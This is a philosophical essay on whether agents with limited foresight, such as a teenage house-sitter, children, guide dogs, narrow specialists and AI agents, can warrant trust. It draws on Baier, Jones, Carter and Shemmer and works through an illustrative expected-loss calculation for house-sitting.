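# Whether Agents with Limited Foresight of Consequences Can Warrant Trust

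## What trust, warrant and foresight mean, and the argument that links them

Trust is an attitude people take towards someone they depend on and who could let them down. Philosophers have mostly studied it between adults, who can think ahead about the consequences of their actions. But people also rely on agents who think ahead much less. They leave a toddler with a teenage babysitter, cross the road behind a guide dog, hand their affairs to a specialist who attends to little outside one field, and give errands to AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions over several steps. Nobody foresees everything, so the difference is one of degree. The question is whether an agent with much less foresight than an ordinary adult can still warrant trust, and in what matters.

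J. Adam Carter's *Therapeutic trust* (2022) begins with someone who is leaving town for the weekend and needs a person to watch the house, feed the pets and water the plants. The candidates are a friend with a long record of responsibility and loyalty, and a 16-year-old nephew with little or no record. Suppose the traveller is the boy's aunt and she gives him the keys. She is then the truster, he is the trustee, and the house, pets and plants are what she entrusts to him. He can feed the pets, but it is less certain that he can anticipate what will happen if he tells two friends the house is empty. Later in the paper, Carter imagines the teenager throwing a party at which somebody steals things from the house.

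### Trust and reliance

That weekend the aunt relies on her nephew, but also on the lock to hold and the freezer to keep running. To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will behave in a certain way, which requires no further attitude towards it. Richard Holton, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, holds that one only has to plan around the supposition, and a person can do that while having doubts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* uses the stock examples of weather and chairs. A person who sits down is vulnerable to the chair giving way, yet many philosophers would deny that anyone trusts a chair. On the usual view, trust is reliance plus something more.

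Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), looked at how people may feel when things go wrong. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had counted only on his habits. Baier concluded that trust is reliance on another's good will. Katherine Hawley replaced good will with commitment. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and someone else eats the leftovers, that person relies on the colleague without trusting them. Once the two have discussed the next day's lunch and are looking forward to it together, the colleague owes an apology for failing to bring it. Other philosophers add an expectation that the trustee will treat the truster's dependence as a reason to act. At the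 other extreme, what Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views hold that trusting someone is just judging the risk of relying on them to be low and then doing so.

These differences between accounts of trust may affect how much foresight a trustee needs. If trust is little more than a favourable prediction, trusting a guide dog may require only that the dog has dependable habits, and what it anticipates matters only so far as it affects those habits. The more an account requires beyond reliance, the more a trustee may have to understand about the truster, and the more likely an agent with limited foresight is to fall short.

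Baier's test needs some care with agents with limited foresight, because poor foresight tends to produce accidents, and someone who fails by accident has betrayed nobody. Jones raised this objection against Holton's view that trust involves a readiness to feel betrayal. A nephew who floods the bathroom because it never occurred to him that the bath would overflow may have been the wrong person to trust without having betrayed anyone.

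People also usually trust someone with a particular thing or task. Baier prefers the three-place form "A trusts B with C", which specifies what is in B's care, to the plain "A trusts B". Someone may trust a neighbour to water a plant but not to look after a daughter. Most philosophers take the three-place form as basic and derive general trust from it. Paul Faulkner objects that an infant trusts its mother with no particular task in mind, and Domenicucci and Holton add that hardly anyone analyses love or friendship in this way. Either way, questions about foresight need the three-place form, because looking after a house requires anticipating very different things from looking after a small cactus.

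The trustee normally also receives some discretion in deciding how to care for C. A trustee has to notice the limits of that discretion. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. Even if he means well, he has taken charge of something nobody put in his care.

### When trust is warranted

Much of the disagreement about agents with limited foresight depends on which sense of "warranted" is meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three. Trust is plausible when the conditions for it exist, which they do not between people who feel only antagonism toward each other. It is well-grounded when the trustee is in fact trustworthy. It is justified when it is rational for the truster to trust, for instance because the evidence is good.

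Trust can be justified without being well-grounded, or the reverse. Suppose the aunt had chosen the friend with the long record, and he had recently begun secretly stealing from people who lent him their keys. Her trust would be justified, since everything she could reasonably have known supported trusting him, but it would not be well-grounded. The nephew, on the other hand, may be fit to look after a house while his aunt has no evidence of it, in which case her trust in him would be well-grounded but not justified.

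In *Therapeutic trust* Carter draws a related distinction by comparing trust with archery, where a skilful shot can miss and a clumsy one can hit. Likewise, a truster can choose carefully, weigh the risks and still be unlucky. Trust succeeds when the trustee takes care of things as entrusted, which is not quite the same as being trustworthy. An untrustworthy nephew can successfully look after a house for a weekend if the phone never rings and no pipe bursts. This matters for agents with limited foresight because an uneventful period tests little of that foresight. A run of good outcomes is some evidence of trustworthiness, but it is weaker than it looks if nothing unusual happened during the run.

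Trust can be justified in two ways. It may be rational because the evidence suggests that the person is trustworthy (truth-directed rationality), or because trusting will do some good (end-directed rationality). A patient in an emergency room may know nothing about the doctors and still do well to trust them, since trusting helps the patient stay calm. The aunt might similarly hand over the keys partly to make her nephew more trustworthy, which philosophers call therapeutic trust. Some philosophers deny that such a purpose can be a reason for full trust.

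Philosophers also disagree about whether the truster must have access to her reasons. On Russell Hardin's account, she makes a rough estimate of the trustee's trustworthiness and corrects it as evidence comes in. Externalists hold that it is enough for a reliable process to have produced her trust, so an aunt who has brought up several teenagers might choose well whom to trust without being able to explain how.

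### What an agent may foresee, and where foresight runs short

Foresight here means the capacity to anticipate the effects of one's possible actions. Psychologists use a wider term, prospection, which Bulley and Irish (2018) apply in *The Functions of Prospection* to everything from low-level sensory prediction to long-term plans. *Construction and Validation of an Anticipatory Thinking Assessment* summarises a taxonomy that sorts prospection by mental operation: simulating events, predicting them, identifying the intentions of the people involved, and planning. For trust, sorting by what the agent foresees is more useful.

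The nephew may foresee effects on the world, such as what happens to a fern without water or a bath with the tap running. He may foresee how other people will react and what they are depending on, for example that the neighbours will mind the noise, or that his aunt has made no other arrangement for the cat because she is counting on him. He may foresee his own performance, such as that he will sleep through Sunday morning unless he sets an alarm. Bulley and Irish note that setting reminders probably takes insight into the limits of one's own future performance. He may also foresee what he stands to gain or lose, and so weigh a party tonight against the loan of a car next year. Laboratory tasks test the same kind of trade-off by asking people to choose between, say, $5 now and $15 in a week.

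A person can be good at foreseeing one kind of consequence and poor at foreseeing another. Someone may know exactly how long a fern lasts without water but not realize that his aunt will be frantic if he doesn't answer the phone. Calling an agent "limited in foresight" therefore isn't very informative unless we specify what it fails to foresee.

Foresight can also be limited in different ways. The most obvious limit is a short horizon, where the agent anticipates only a few minutes, days or steps ahead. An agent can also be immature, meaning that its foresight is still developing, and young children are the usual example. A narrow agent anticipates effects on its own task and little else, though it may anticipate those effects far ahead.

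An agent that can see far may still miss what is near, so the second limit does not reduce to the first. In the thirteenth-century *Summa Theologica*, Thomas Aquinas considered the objection that anyone who can see far must also see what is near, and rejected it. He made foresight the principal part of prudence, because it directs present action towards a distant end, but he listed circumspection separately. Foresight picks out what is by its nature suited to the end, and circumspection checks whether it still suits the end in the circumstances. He wrote that showing someone signs of love is generally a fitting way to win their love, but stops being so if they suspect flattery. A planner who considered only how means lead to ends would miss this, however far ahead the planner looked. Aquinas also answered the objection that circumstances are infinite and so nobody can attend to them all.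 He replied that although the possible circumstances are infinite, the actual ones are finite, and only a few of them influence the judgment.

The remaining limit is failing to use a forecast one could make. Bulley and Irish's review includes an unpublished study of 297 people, in which some participants imagined specific events in their own future while choosing between smaller, sooner and larger, later sums, and others pictured something neutral such as folding paper. Those who imagined the future chose the later reward more often, even when the event was as unwelcome as food poisoning. They presumably had the capacity to think ahead before anyone prompted them. Bulley and Irish also describe patients with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, who pursue immediate rewards with little apparent regard for the outcome although they know the behaviour is inappropriate. These patients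 are a less clear example, because they also have marked difficulty imagining the future at all, and knowing that an act is inappropriate is not the same as foreseeing its effects.

The difference determines what would help. A note on the fridge about the neighbours may be enough for a nephew who would have thought of them if he had paused, but it will help much less if he cannot see why music at two in the morning would bother anybody.

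### The argument against trusting agents with limited foresight

With these terms in place, the doubt about such agents can take the form of an argument:

1. Trust in an agent, in some matter, is warranted only if the agent is trustworthy in that matter.
2. An agent is trustworthy in a matter only if it is competent in it and responds fittingly to the truster.
3. An agent can be competent and respond fittingly only if it can anticipate the relevant effects of its actions.
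4. Some agents cannot anticipate those effects.
5. Therefore trust in those agents, in that matter, is not warranted.

The conclusion follows if the terms keep the same meaning throughout, but both "warranted" and "relevant effects" can change meaning from one line to the next.

If "warranted" means well-grounded, premise 1 is true by definition. If it means justified, the case of the thieving friend counts against the premise as it stands. A defender could say that the two cases differ, since the aunt did not know about her friend's thefts but may know that her nephew does not think ahead. That reply is strong against trust based on evidence but weaker against trust based on what trusting will achieve, so the section on trusting someone in order to make them trustworthy is the main test of premise 1.

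Theorists of trust agree on the competence half of premise 2. In *Trust*, her Tanner Lectures, Baier described trust as including a belief in the other's good will and competence, and held that this belief grounds the truster's willingness to grant discretionary powers. The other half, that the agent "responds fittingly", is harder to specify. The phrase is a placeholder for whatever trustworthiness adds to skill, and a risk-assessment theorist would fill it with any willingness that lasts. The sections on good will and on commitments examine two richer answers. Evidence on whether people trust those who do not weigh consequences tests the premise from the truster's side, and the section on artificial agents addresses whether a machine could meet the requirement.

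The argument depends most on premise 3, which is also the premise with the least agreement. The next section covers the competence half and how much foresight a task requires. The sections on good will and commitments return to premise 3, since being aware that others are counting on you seems to require foresight about other people, and taking on only what you can deliver seems to require foresight about yourself. The section on concern for the future as a motive for keeping trust covers foresight of one's own gains and losses.

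One doubt about premise 3 applies to all of these. Baier discusses a child whose parent sends him to post an important letter and who finds the mailbox sealed. The parent trusts him to bring the letter back, not to leave it on the ledge or wander off in search of another box. He may bring it back because he pictures what could happen to a letter on a ledge, or only because he has a rule to come home when something odd happens. If the rule is enough, a trustee can sometimes handle unexpected events without much foresight.

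Premise 4 is a factual claim, and the evidence is in the sections on children and adolescents and on what AI agents foresee. The word "cannot" fits an agent whose horizon is too short or whose attention is too narrow. An agent that merely neglects to use a forecast is able to anticipate the effects, so the argument as stated does not apply to it. The premise also depends on which effects are relevant, and the truster partly controls this by choosing what to hand over. For example, a boy who has no idea what a party can do to a house may still foresee everything that matters in looking after a cactus. The section on limiting what an AI agent may do, or how far ahead it plans, covers whether a smaller task can bring the relevant effects within what the agent can foresee.

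## How much foresight a task demands

Nearly every account of trust requires the trustee to be competent. If the aunt knew that her nephew would kill the fern whatever he intended, his affection for her would give her no reason to leave it with him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts moral skills, such as knowing what honesty or caring involves, as part of competence. It adds that nobody has to be competent at everything, since optimism about the trustee in at least one area is enough. So competence may require much more foresight for some tasks than for others.

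### Skill and judgment

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, the management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) reviewed earlier lists of what leads one person to trust another, some with as many as ten items, and reduced them to three. Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence within a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do the truster good, apart from any profit in it, and integrity is holding to principles the truster finds acceptable. Each comes in degrees and can vary independently of the others. A mentor may wish a younger employee well but seriously harm the employee's career by not knowing who in the company should hear about what. This mentor seems to lack foresight about other people, since the harm comes from not anticipating what a given manager will do with a piece of news.

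*The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* (Mayer and Davis, 1999) tested the model in a 14-month field study. Employees came to trust top management more after the company introduced an appraisal system they found more acceptable, and the three factors mediated the effect. This supports the model as a description of why people trust. It is much weaker evidence about what makes trust well-grounded, because employees can misjudge their managers' ability.

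In *Whom Do We Trust?*, Maria Banu distinguishes between two senses of competence, having the skills a task calls for and being able to judge how to apply them in the case at hand. Banu imagines a colleague with long experience and an impressive list of finished projects who keeps failing to fit her expertise to what the present project needs. Her co-workers have good reasons to trust her but are still wary. Similarly, the nephew may be able to use a watering can without being able to tell whether a fern with yellow leaves needs more water or less. Judging how to apply a skill takes most of the foresight, because it usually means comparing the consequences of applying it in different ways.

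Banu also suggests why philosophers say so little about competence. People take it for granted in personal relationships, and when a friend lets them down they tend to suspect bad intentions, since everyone is supposed to know what honesty is. Incompetence is also less blameworthy than ill will. But people cannot take competence for granted in children and other agents who foresee little.

How reliable someone has to be also depends on the task. Carter's *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust* treats competence as a disposition to perform well in a given domain. Carter points out that a baseball player may count as a competent hitter while succeeding about 30% of the time, whereas someone who falls off a bicycle on more than half of their attempts can't ride one. The test assumes normal conditions, so skidding on abnormally slick roads doesn't show that a person can't drive. But the test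 fits house-sitting badly, because people want someone in the house partly in case conditions don't stay normal. A burst pipe is an abnormal event for someone who has agreed to water the plants, but dealing with it is part of the job for someone who has agreed to look after the house.

### Entrusting and discretion

Baier argues that people hand such jobs over because nobody can look after everything she cares about by herself. To get help, she has to let others close enough to those things to damage them. On Baier's account, trusting is therefore a kind of entrusting that gives the trusted person some discretion. She later described this account as "much criticized" and, in her *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997), said that she had tried to cancel any suggestion that trust begins with an explicit choice.

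Her postmen show why discretion is useful. In Greek villages and small Austrian towns, they read her mail and announced the news as they handed it over. Ordinarily this would be prying, and it could make blackmail possible. But because they knew her plans, they also knew when she had moved, and delivered to the new address without being told. A postman who considered only the address on the envelope would have been less risky but also less useful to her.

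Using discretion well requires knowing which decisions are one's own to make, as well as foreseeing effects. The babysitter who paints the nursery purple may have correctly predicted how the walls would look, but he was wrong about whose decision it was. Baier thinks normal people can pick up the cues that mark the limits of what they have been entrusted with, but an immature trustee may well miss them. Taking a longer view than a task calls for can also be a way of failing at it. Baier imagines a stranger who seizes a library user from behind to teach her to be more careful. The stranger is thinking of her long-term safety, but she had entrusted the strangers around her only with her peace and safety at that moment.

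In *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, Yonatan Shemmer (2025) argues that nobody can give instructions complete enough to make discretion unnecessary. In one example, Limor asks Deedee to deliver a package to the Clarkes at 39 Marlborough Road. The road may be closed, the Clarkes may have moved to number 45 or to Dubai, or a trembling child may open the door and explain that her parents should have come home last night. Limor cannot list every possibility. Nor can she cover them all with a general rule to bring the package back, since somebody might have attached a bomb to it. A rule that failed only in such a far-fetched case would still be very good, but Shemmer also gives more ordinary cases. A boss asks for four fancy pastries for four important guests, and the only bakery in town has three left. Someone following the rule "Do as much of the task as you can" would bring three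 and offend one guest, when it would be better to bring none.

Shemmer's own standard is that the trustee should act as the truster would have wanted if she had thought about the situation. The standard needs some refinement. Suppose Dora gets drunk at a friend's party and gives the friend her car keys to keep until the end of the evening. By then she is even drunker and wants them back. The friend should go by what a sober Dora would want, because Dora would probably have wanted that when she handed over the keys. Shemmer also limits how much the truster's wishes can demand of the trustee.

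A trustee who follows this standard has to anticipate what each option would lead to and how the truster would regard it. Shemmer holds that the truster's wishes usually determine a right answer, and that trustees have leeway because that answer is hard to find out. On this view, knowing the truster well makes someone a better trustee. The nephew, who has known his aunt all his life, might sometimes choose better than a stranger with more foresight.

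Other things being equal, the more discretion a trustee has, the more he must foresee to use it well. When an aunt writes her nephew the instruction "water the fern on Saturday", she has already worked out what happens to a fern without water, and he only needs to recognise the fern and know what day it is. If she leaves him to decide what the fern needs, he has to compare the effects of watering it, moving it and leaving it alone. Every further decision she hands over adds another comparison.

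Discretion doesn't always demand much foresight. Choosing which plants to water first takes almost none, since the result is about the same either way. The foresight required depends on how much the options differ in their effects on things the aunt cares about. A trustee can also follow a rule instead of forecasting, like the child who brings the letter home from the sealed mailbox, although Shemmer's cases show that rules will sometimes give the wrong result. Shemmer also assumes that the trustee can't contact the truster. If he can, she may do some of the foreseeing for him.

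### A house-sitting calculation

An example with invented figures shows how much these differences can matter. Suppose the aunt leaves her nephew a list of plants to water. He fails 5% of the time, an adult house-sitter would fail 2% of the time, and a failure costs $20 in dead plants. Now suppose she instead tells him to "look after the house". Each weekend has a 5% chance of trouble, such as a leak, that will cost $4,000 unless somebody averts it. The nephew would avert it 30% of the time and the adult 90% of the time. The expected loss is the chance of trouble, times the chance of failing to avert it, times the cost.

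| Instruction | Nephew's expected loss | Adult's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Water the plants on the list | 0.05 × $20 = $1 | 0.02 × $20 = $0.40 |
| Look after the house | 0.05 × 0.7 × $4,000 = $140 | 0.05 × 0.1 × $4,000 = $20 |
| Look after the house, and phone me if anything looks odd | 0.05 × 0.2 × $4,000 = $40 | $20 (left unchanged for simplicity) |

Choosing the nephew over the adult costs the aunt an expected 60 cents with the list, which she would hardly notice, and $120 with the house. Part of the increase comes from the higher stakes, but the nephew also does worse relative to the adult, as his expected loss rises from two and a half times the adult's to seven times.

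The instruction to phone his aunt raises the nephew's chance of averting the trouble to 8 in 10 and cuts the expected loss by $100, without improving his foresight. He only has to notice that a damp patch on the ceiling wasn't there yesterday, and his aunt can tell him what it will lead to. If the adult charged $50 more than the nephew, hiring the adult would be worth the extra money only if the nephew had no instruction to phone.

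The instruction works only if the aunt answers the phone and the trouble looks odd to the nephew, and a slow leak behind a cupboard may not. The instruction would also do little about trouble he causes himself, since he may not find it odd to have two friends over, and then twenty.

Lloyd J. Carr's *Trust: an analysis of some aspects* proposes that a truster should have stronger evidence of trustworthiness when the trustee has more autonomy and the risk is greater, especially when the stakes are high. That seems right, but the aunt would find it hard to get such evidence from a track record. If weekends are independent, the nephew would get through ten of them without a $4,000 loss about 70% of the time (0.965 to the tenth power), even without the phone instruction. The adult would do so about 95% of the time, so a clean record over ten weekends is only about 1.4 times as likely from someone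 with the adult's competence as from someone with the nephew's. The aunt might learn more in five minutes by asking the nephew what he would do if he found the carpet wet.

### Guide dogs and specialists

Someone might reply that none of this counts against agents with limited foresight in general. People usually trust an agent with a particular task, and they can choose one small enough for that agent to handle.

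Guide dogs are probably the best case for this reply. Carr's examples of trust include a blind woman who trusts her dog to get her past obstacles it has not met before. He allows trustees that are not moral agents, though he later sets the dog aside, suggesting that trust in an animal falls between trust in a person and trust in a smart machine. The dog is competent, but whether the woman trusts it or only relies on it depends on what else trust requires. It also has a little discretion, since it may have to choose which side of a ladder to pass. But it needs to anticipate only the next few metres, because the woman knows where they are going and why.

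Specialists with tunnel vision are a harder case. Mayer and colleagues describe a technical expert whom a company trusts with analysis but not with making first contact with an important customer. The company can send someone else to the customer, but often the truster cannot divide the work this way. Baier observes that people have to let surgeons and plumbers decide just what should be done. Imagine a heating engineer who seals every draught in an old house and correctly predicts the fuel savings for the next twenty years, but never considers where the moisture will go. This engineer can see much further ahead than a guide dog but may still be the worse trustee, because the dog's task is about as narrow as its attention, whereas the engineer was free to alter the whole house while attending to one aspect of it.

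The engineer's case suggests a more general objection, that narrow tasks have effects beyond the task itself. Water from an overfilled flowerpot may drip into the flat below, and a dog that steers its owner around a puddle may steer her into a cyclist. Shemmer points out that when you ask someone to mail a package as fast as possible, you expect them, without having to say so, not to kill the two people ahead of them in the queue. So when you entrust someone with C, their effects on other things count too.

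Confining trust to a narrow matter therefore works only when the side effects are small or somebody else is watching for them. The guide dog's owner listens for traffic, and other pedestrians usually get out of the way. Nobody watches for the side effects of the heating engineer's work unless the client thinks of hiring a surveyor. Otherwise, the trustee has to foresee the side effects too, which makes the task broader than it looked. The section on limiting what an AI agent may do considers the same strategy for software.

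A task's side effects can harm people outside the trust relationship. Shemmer argues that criminals can trust one another, and that a hitman who reveals the plan to the police acts morally but is not trustworthy. If so, a nephew who keeps his aunt's plants perfectly healthy but ruins the downstairs neighbour's ceiling might not have let his aunt down, at least if she cares only about the plants, though she may still have been wrong to give him the job.

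### Why nobody has to foresee everything

Once we count effects outside the task, it is not obvious where to stop. In 2000 James Lenman argued that we have no idea what most of the consequences of our actions will be. He meant this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its consequences. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. The helper gets home slightly later and delays other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is very likely to change which child they conceive. Everything that child does is then an effect of helping the old lady.

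Such effects don't fade with time, because the number of people affected grows with each generation. We also can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out. If the effects are independent, equal in size, and each equally likely to be good or bad, the expected size of their total grows with the square root of their number. With ten thousand effects, the average imbalance would be about 80 times the size of a single effect. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another.

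Lenman was criticizing a moral theory, but his observation is also a problem for the argument against trusting agents with limited foresight. Premise 3 requires an agent to anticipate the relevant effects of its actions. If all effects are relevant, no adult has ever met this condition, and the argument implies that nobody has ever been trustworthy. Anyone who argues against trusting the nephew must therefore say which effects are relevant.

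Lenman's critics mostly accept that we are ignorant of remote effects and deny that this ignorance has the consequences he claims.

- Greaves argues that in simple cases, such as the old lady's, we have no more reason to expect the unforeseen effects to favour one act than the other. They then drop out of the comparison of expected value, which depends only on foreseeable effects.
- *Clues for Consequentialists* uses statistical theory to argue that we have good reason to believe certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if we can't trace the distant effects of any one act.
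- Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, holds that the argument should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in a mind-independent world.
- *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as Lenman's paper, adds that what fundamentally matters is a separate question from whether we can reliably track it.

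Greaves's argument relies on a principle of indifference, by which we should give equal probability to possibilities when our evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and it has a well-known difficulty. Suppose I am about to take a book from a shelf, and all you know about the covers is that each has a single colour. The chance of a red one seems to be one half if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but much less if you list all the colours. Greaves thinks the principle is still sound enough for simple cases, but accepts that it doesn't apply in some complex cases, where the problem is real. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

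Trust doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. When the aunt left her nephew in charge of the house for a weekend, she didn't also make him responsible for which people will be born in the next century. He needs to anticipate effects on what she entrusted to him and side effects she would expect a sensible person to avoid, and only where these effects differ between his options. How reliably he must anticipate them depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

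Greaves's definition of a foreseeable effect is useful here, with one change. It includes very unlikely effects, provided that the choice of action clearly alters their probability, so a burst pipe can be foreseeable even if it happens on few weekends. But Greaves measures expected value by the agent's own beliefs, or perhaps by the agent's evidence. Using the agent's beliefs would make a test of competence far too lenient, because a nephew who sincerely thinks a wet carpet will dry by itself would pass. The standard has to depend on the task, so here it is what someone competent at looking after a house would foresee. By that standard, the nephew can be competent with the list of plants but not with the house, though he may become competent enough with the house once he has a phone number to call.

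## Good will and the awareness that someone is counting on you

An agent can be competent at a task and still be a poor choice to trust with it. The aunt wouldn't leave her cat with a vet who disliked her enough to neglect it. Baier holds that the trustee must also have some good will toward the truster. As a first approximation, she describes trust as accepting that someone could show you ill will, or a lack of good will, while not expecting them to. The good will can be minimal. A shopper may trust a grocer who mainly wants profits, so long as he also doesn't want his food to harm his customers.

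Good will seems to take very little foresight. A small child can be fond of his aunt without being able to predict anything about next week. If trust requires skill and good will, agents with limited foresight might meet the second requirement fairly easily.

### The kind but heedless helper

In her Tanner Lectures, Baier discusses a well-meaning father from John Updike's story "Trust Me". He coaxes his three-year-old son, Harold, into jumping into the deep end of a swimming pool and promises to catch him. The father misses, Harold goes under, and the father pulls him out coughing. Harold's mother then slaps the father. Harold grows up still trusting his father and distrusting his mother, and Baier finds this quite understandable. The father wanted to share the fun but misjudged what the two of them could manage, and she writes that incompetence is easier to remedy than ill will.

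Harold is fictional, and his loyalty suggests at most that people forgive those who mean well. It doesn't mean his trust that his father would catch him was well grounded. Baier adds that Harold learned what not to expect from his father, so he presumably went on trusting him with fewer things. Her remark about remedies also fits some agents better than others. An adult who drops a child once can allow for the child's weight next time, but an eight-year-old who doesn't think ahead can't learn to by the weekend.

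A defender of the good-will view can say that the father had good will but lacked competence. Carelessness is harder to classify, because a careless person may have the skill and wish nobody any harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katherine Hawley objected that good-will accounts imply that distrusting someone involves expecting ill will, yet people distrust the careless without expecting any. One could answer that enough carelessness amounts to a shortage of good will, since people usually look out for what they care about. That seems right about a nephew who could have thought of the neighbours and didn't bother, but it would be unfair to one who couldn't have thought of them.

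A more basic question is whether anyone can have good will towards people whose interests he cannot foresee affecting. Suppose the woman next door works nights and sleeps in the afternoon, and the nephew, not knowing this, plays loud music at three o'clock. He may wish his aunt's neighbours well, and he would turn the music down if he knew. In that sense he has good will towards her, but it can't change what he does until he realises that the music is keeping her awake. Good will needs almost no foresight as an attitude, but to guide action it needs foresight of effects on the person concerned. A truster depends on what the trustee does, so she needs his good will to guide his actions. The good-will view therefore still requires foresight, though mostly as part of the competence half of trustworthiness.

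### Why Jones gave up good will

In 1996 Karen Jones defended a modified version of Baier's view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, she held that trust combines optimism about a person's good will with an expectation that the thought of your counting on her will move her favourably. The added expectation helps explain why people sometimes don't want to be trusted. They may well object to a colleague counting on them, though hardly anyone objects to a colleague's optimism about their good will. It also helps the account handle Richard Holton's example of a confidence trickster, who relies on a victim's good will without trusting the victim.

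Jones later dropped good will and kept the awareness that someone is counting on you. If good will means friendly feeling, the view leaves out a conscientious doctor who doesn't much like her patients. If it also covers honesty, conscientiousness and integrity, having good will means only having some positive motive, which may not be directed at the truster. A trustworthy person also doesn't have to feel kindly at every moment. Jones describes how someone can spend a morning snarling at the whole world and still come through for people.

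Her replacement account appeared as "Trustworthiness" in the journal *Ethics* in 2012. In a draft of that article, *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, she first asks why anyone needs the concept of trust when we can already speak of relying on people, clocks and rivers. She answers that people can respond to another person's dependence in a way that the rest of nature cannot. To count on something, in her sense, is to plan around an expectation that will leave you worse off if it turns out false. The aunt is counting on her nephew in this sense, since she has planned on his help and hasn't booked a cattery.

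Jones then points out that a river can flood the basement but cannot control its own behaviour or anticipate anyone else's, whereas animals can do both. When one dog signals that it is about to attack, submit or play, another adjusts its behaviour, which Jones calls a first level of interactive sophistication. Humans can also take into account that other people's plans depend on what those people expect them to do. This requires a theory of mind, the ability to think about other people's beliefs, desires and expectations. With it, the nephew can work out that his aunt has made no other arrangement because she expects him on Saturday. She can then count on him to respond to the fact that she is counting on him.

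Jones adds that people can expect such a response from each other only if they have reached "a sufficient level of maturity". She doesn't specify the level, so her account leaves open whether a six-year-old reaches it. The section on children and adolescents covers the evidence.

But anticipating what other people think isn't enough for trust. Jones gives the example of share traders, who may hold elaborate views about what everybody thinks everybody else will do. Each trader's success depends on the others' choices, and each knows it, but nobody expects the others to hold on to their shares for his sake.

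On Jones's definition, a person is trustworthy towards someone in some domain if she is competent in that domain and disposed to treat the fact that the other person is counting on her as a compelling reason to do what they are counting on her to do. Other considerations can outweigh a compelling reason, but not easily. Good will or conscientiousness may explain why she treats the other person's reliance as a reason. Alfano and Huijts give the same definition in *Trust in Institutions and Governance* and warn that knowledge is only half of what it requires. Someone may know all about another person's needs and fears without treating them as a reason to do anything.

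Jones rules out fear as a source of trustworthiness, however reliable it makes people. A nephew who is terrified of his aunt may keep close track of what she expects, but he acts to avoid punishment. If he were certain she would never find out about the cat, her dependence on him would no longer affect what he did.

### Seeing dependence without seeing far ahead

Responsiveness in Jones's sense takes some foresight, but sometimes only a little. When you see that someone is counting on you, you see that she will be worse off if you let her down. You don't have to know how the harm will unfold or what will happen a month later.

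Suppose a father carrying a box of glasses in both arms asks his young daughter to hold the door. She may not know what glasses cost or how long broken ones take to sweep up. But if she understands that he can't manage the door himself and has started walking because she said she would hold it, she has the understanding that this part of Jones's account requires. Whether children of a given age understand this is again a question for the developmental evidence, but the task doesn't require her to look more than a few seconds ahead.

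By contrast, the heating engineer can make twenty-year forecasts but might lack good will or the awareness that someone is counting on him. Suppose he tells his client the work will take four days, so she sends her elderly mother to stay with a cousin for that long. On the third day he leaves the work unfinished to start a more interesting job across town. He may not have noticed that she had planned around his estimate, or he may have noticed and not cared, and his skill at forecasting wouldn't correct either failing.

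This makes premise 3 of the argument against trusting such agents more precise. On Jones's account, the trustee needs foresight about the task to be competent and awareness of another person's dependence to respond fittingly. Limited foresight threatens competence much more than this awareness, so the daughter may be perfectly responsive and still be the wrong person to carry the glasses.

Knowing that someone is counting on you can also make up for some missing foresight about the task. A nephew who realises that his aunt is counting on him has a reason to phone her when something looks odd, even if she forgot to tell him to.

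Jones notes that some people are too quick to think someone is counting on them, which makes them meddlesome, while others don't notice until they have let that person down. A trustee also has to grasp roughly what the other person is counting on him for, which is often a loosely defined project rather than a single action. Jones thinks this usually takes social knowledge beyond knowledge of one individual. Even a person who would gladly respond if she knew when and how can find it hard to be trustworthy towards someone from a very different culture.

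### Signalling what one can be relied on for

A trustworthy person is of little use to people who can't tell that she is trustworthy. Jones therefore describes a further kind, *rich trustworthiness*, in which others can count on a person in at least some domains and she is also willing and able to signal reliably which ones. Saying "you can trust me" doesn't achieve much, so people normally signal this by their actions, such as doing something useful before anyone asks.

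The capacities involved are considerably more demanding. The person has to know the limits of her competence and anticipate how others will read her behaviour, including signals she doesn't mean to send. A 16-year-old's age alone may put off people who might otherwise trust him. A heating engineer's van may suggest that he understands houses in general, when he only understands their heating. On Jones's account, each of them would have to notice the misleading signal and correct it. A richly trustworthy person would also tell people when they were counting on her by mistake, instead of ignoring them.

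Many agents with limited foresight probably do worse here than at basic trustworthiness. A five-year-old who reliably feeds a goldfish may insist just as confidently that he can drive the car. But someone else can supply part of what is missing. Alfano and Huijts describe vouching, where one person makes himself accountable if another fails to prove trustworthy. They argue that this gives the truster a reason, though not a conclusive one, to extend trust, partly because people competent in a field tend to judge competence in it better than average. A mother who knows exactly what her son can do could vouch for him to his aunt. The school that trained a guide dog does something similar for the dog, although Alfano and Huijts have people and institutions in mind.

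### Whether dogs and small children are exceptions

People do seem to trust dogs and small children, which is a difficulty for Jones's account if neither has the awareness she describes. Magnus (2014) interviewed guide dog handlers for *The role of trust in binding the perspectives of guide dogs*. They often called trust the cornerstone of good teamwork but found it hard to explain what they meant. Popular Science's *Robots can’t replace guide dogs* describes handlers who gradually gave up control and learned to trust their dogs.

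Magnus suggests that such trust rests on two assumptions. One is that the dog is an autonomous being with its own needs and its own way of perceiving the world, rather than just a technical aid. The other is that the dog can learn duties and carry them out as humans intend. No one assumes this much about a lock, but it doesn't amount to assuming that the dog understands its handler's plans.

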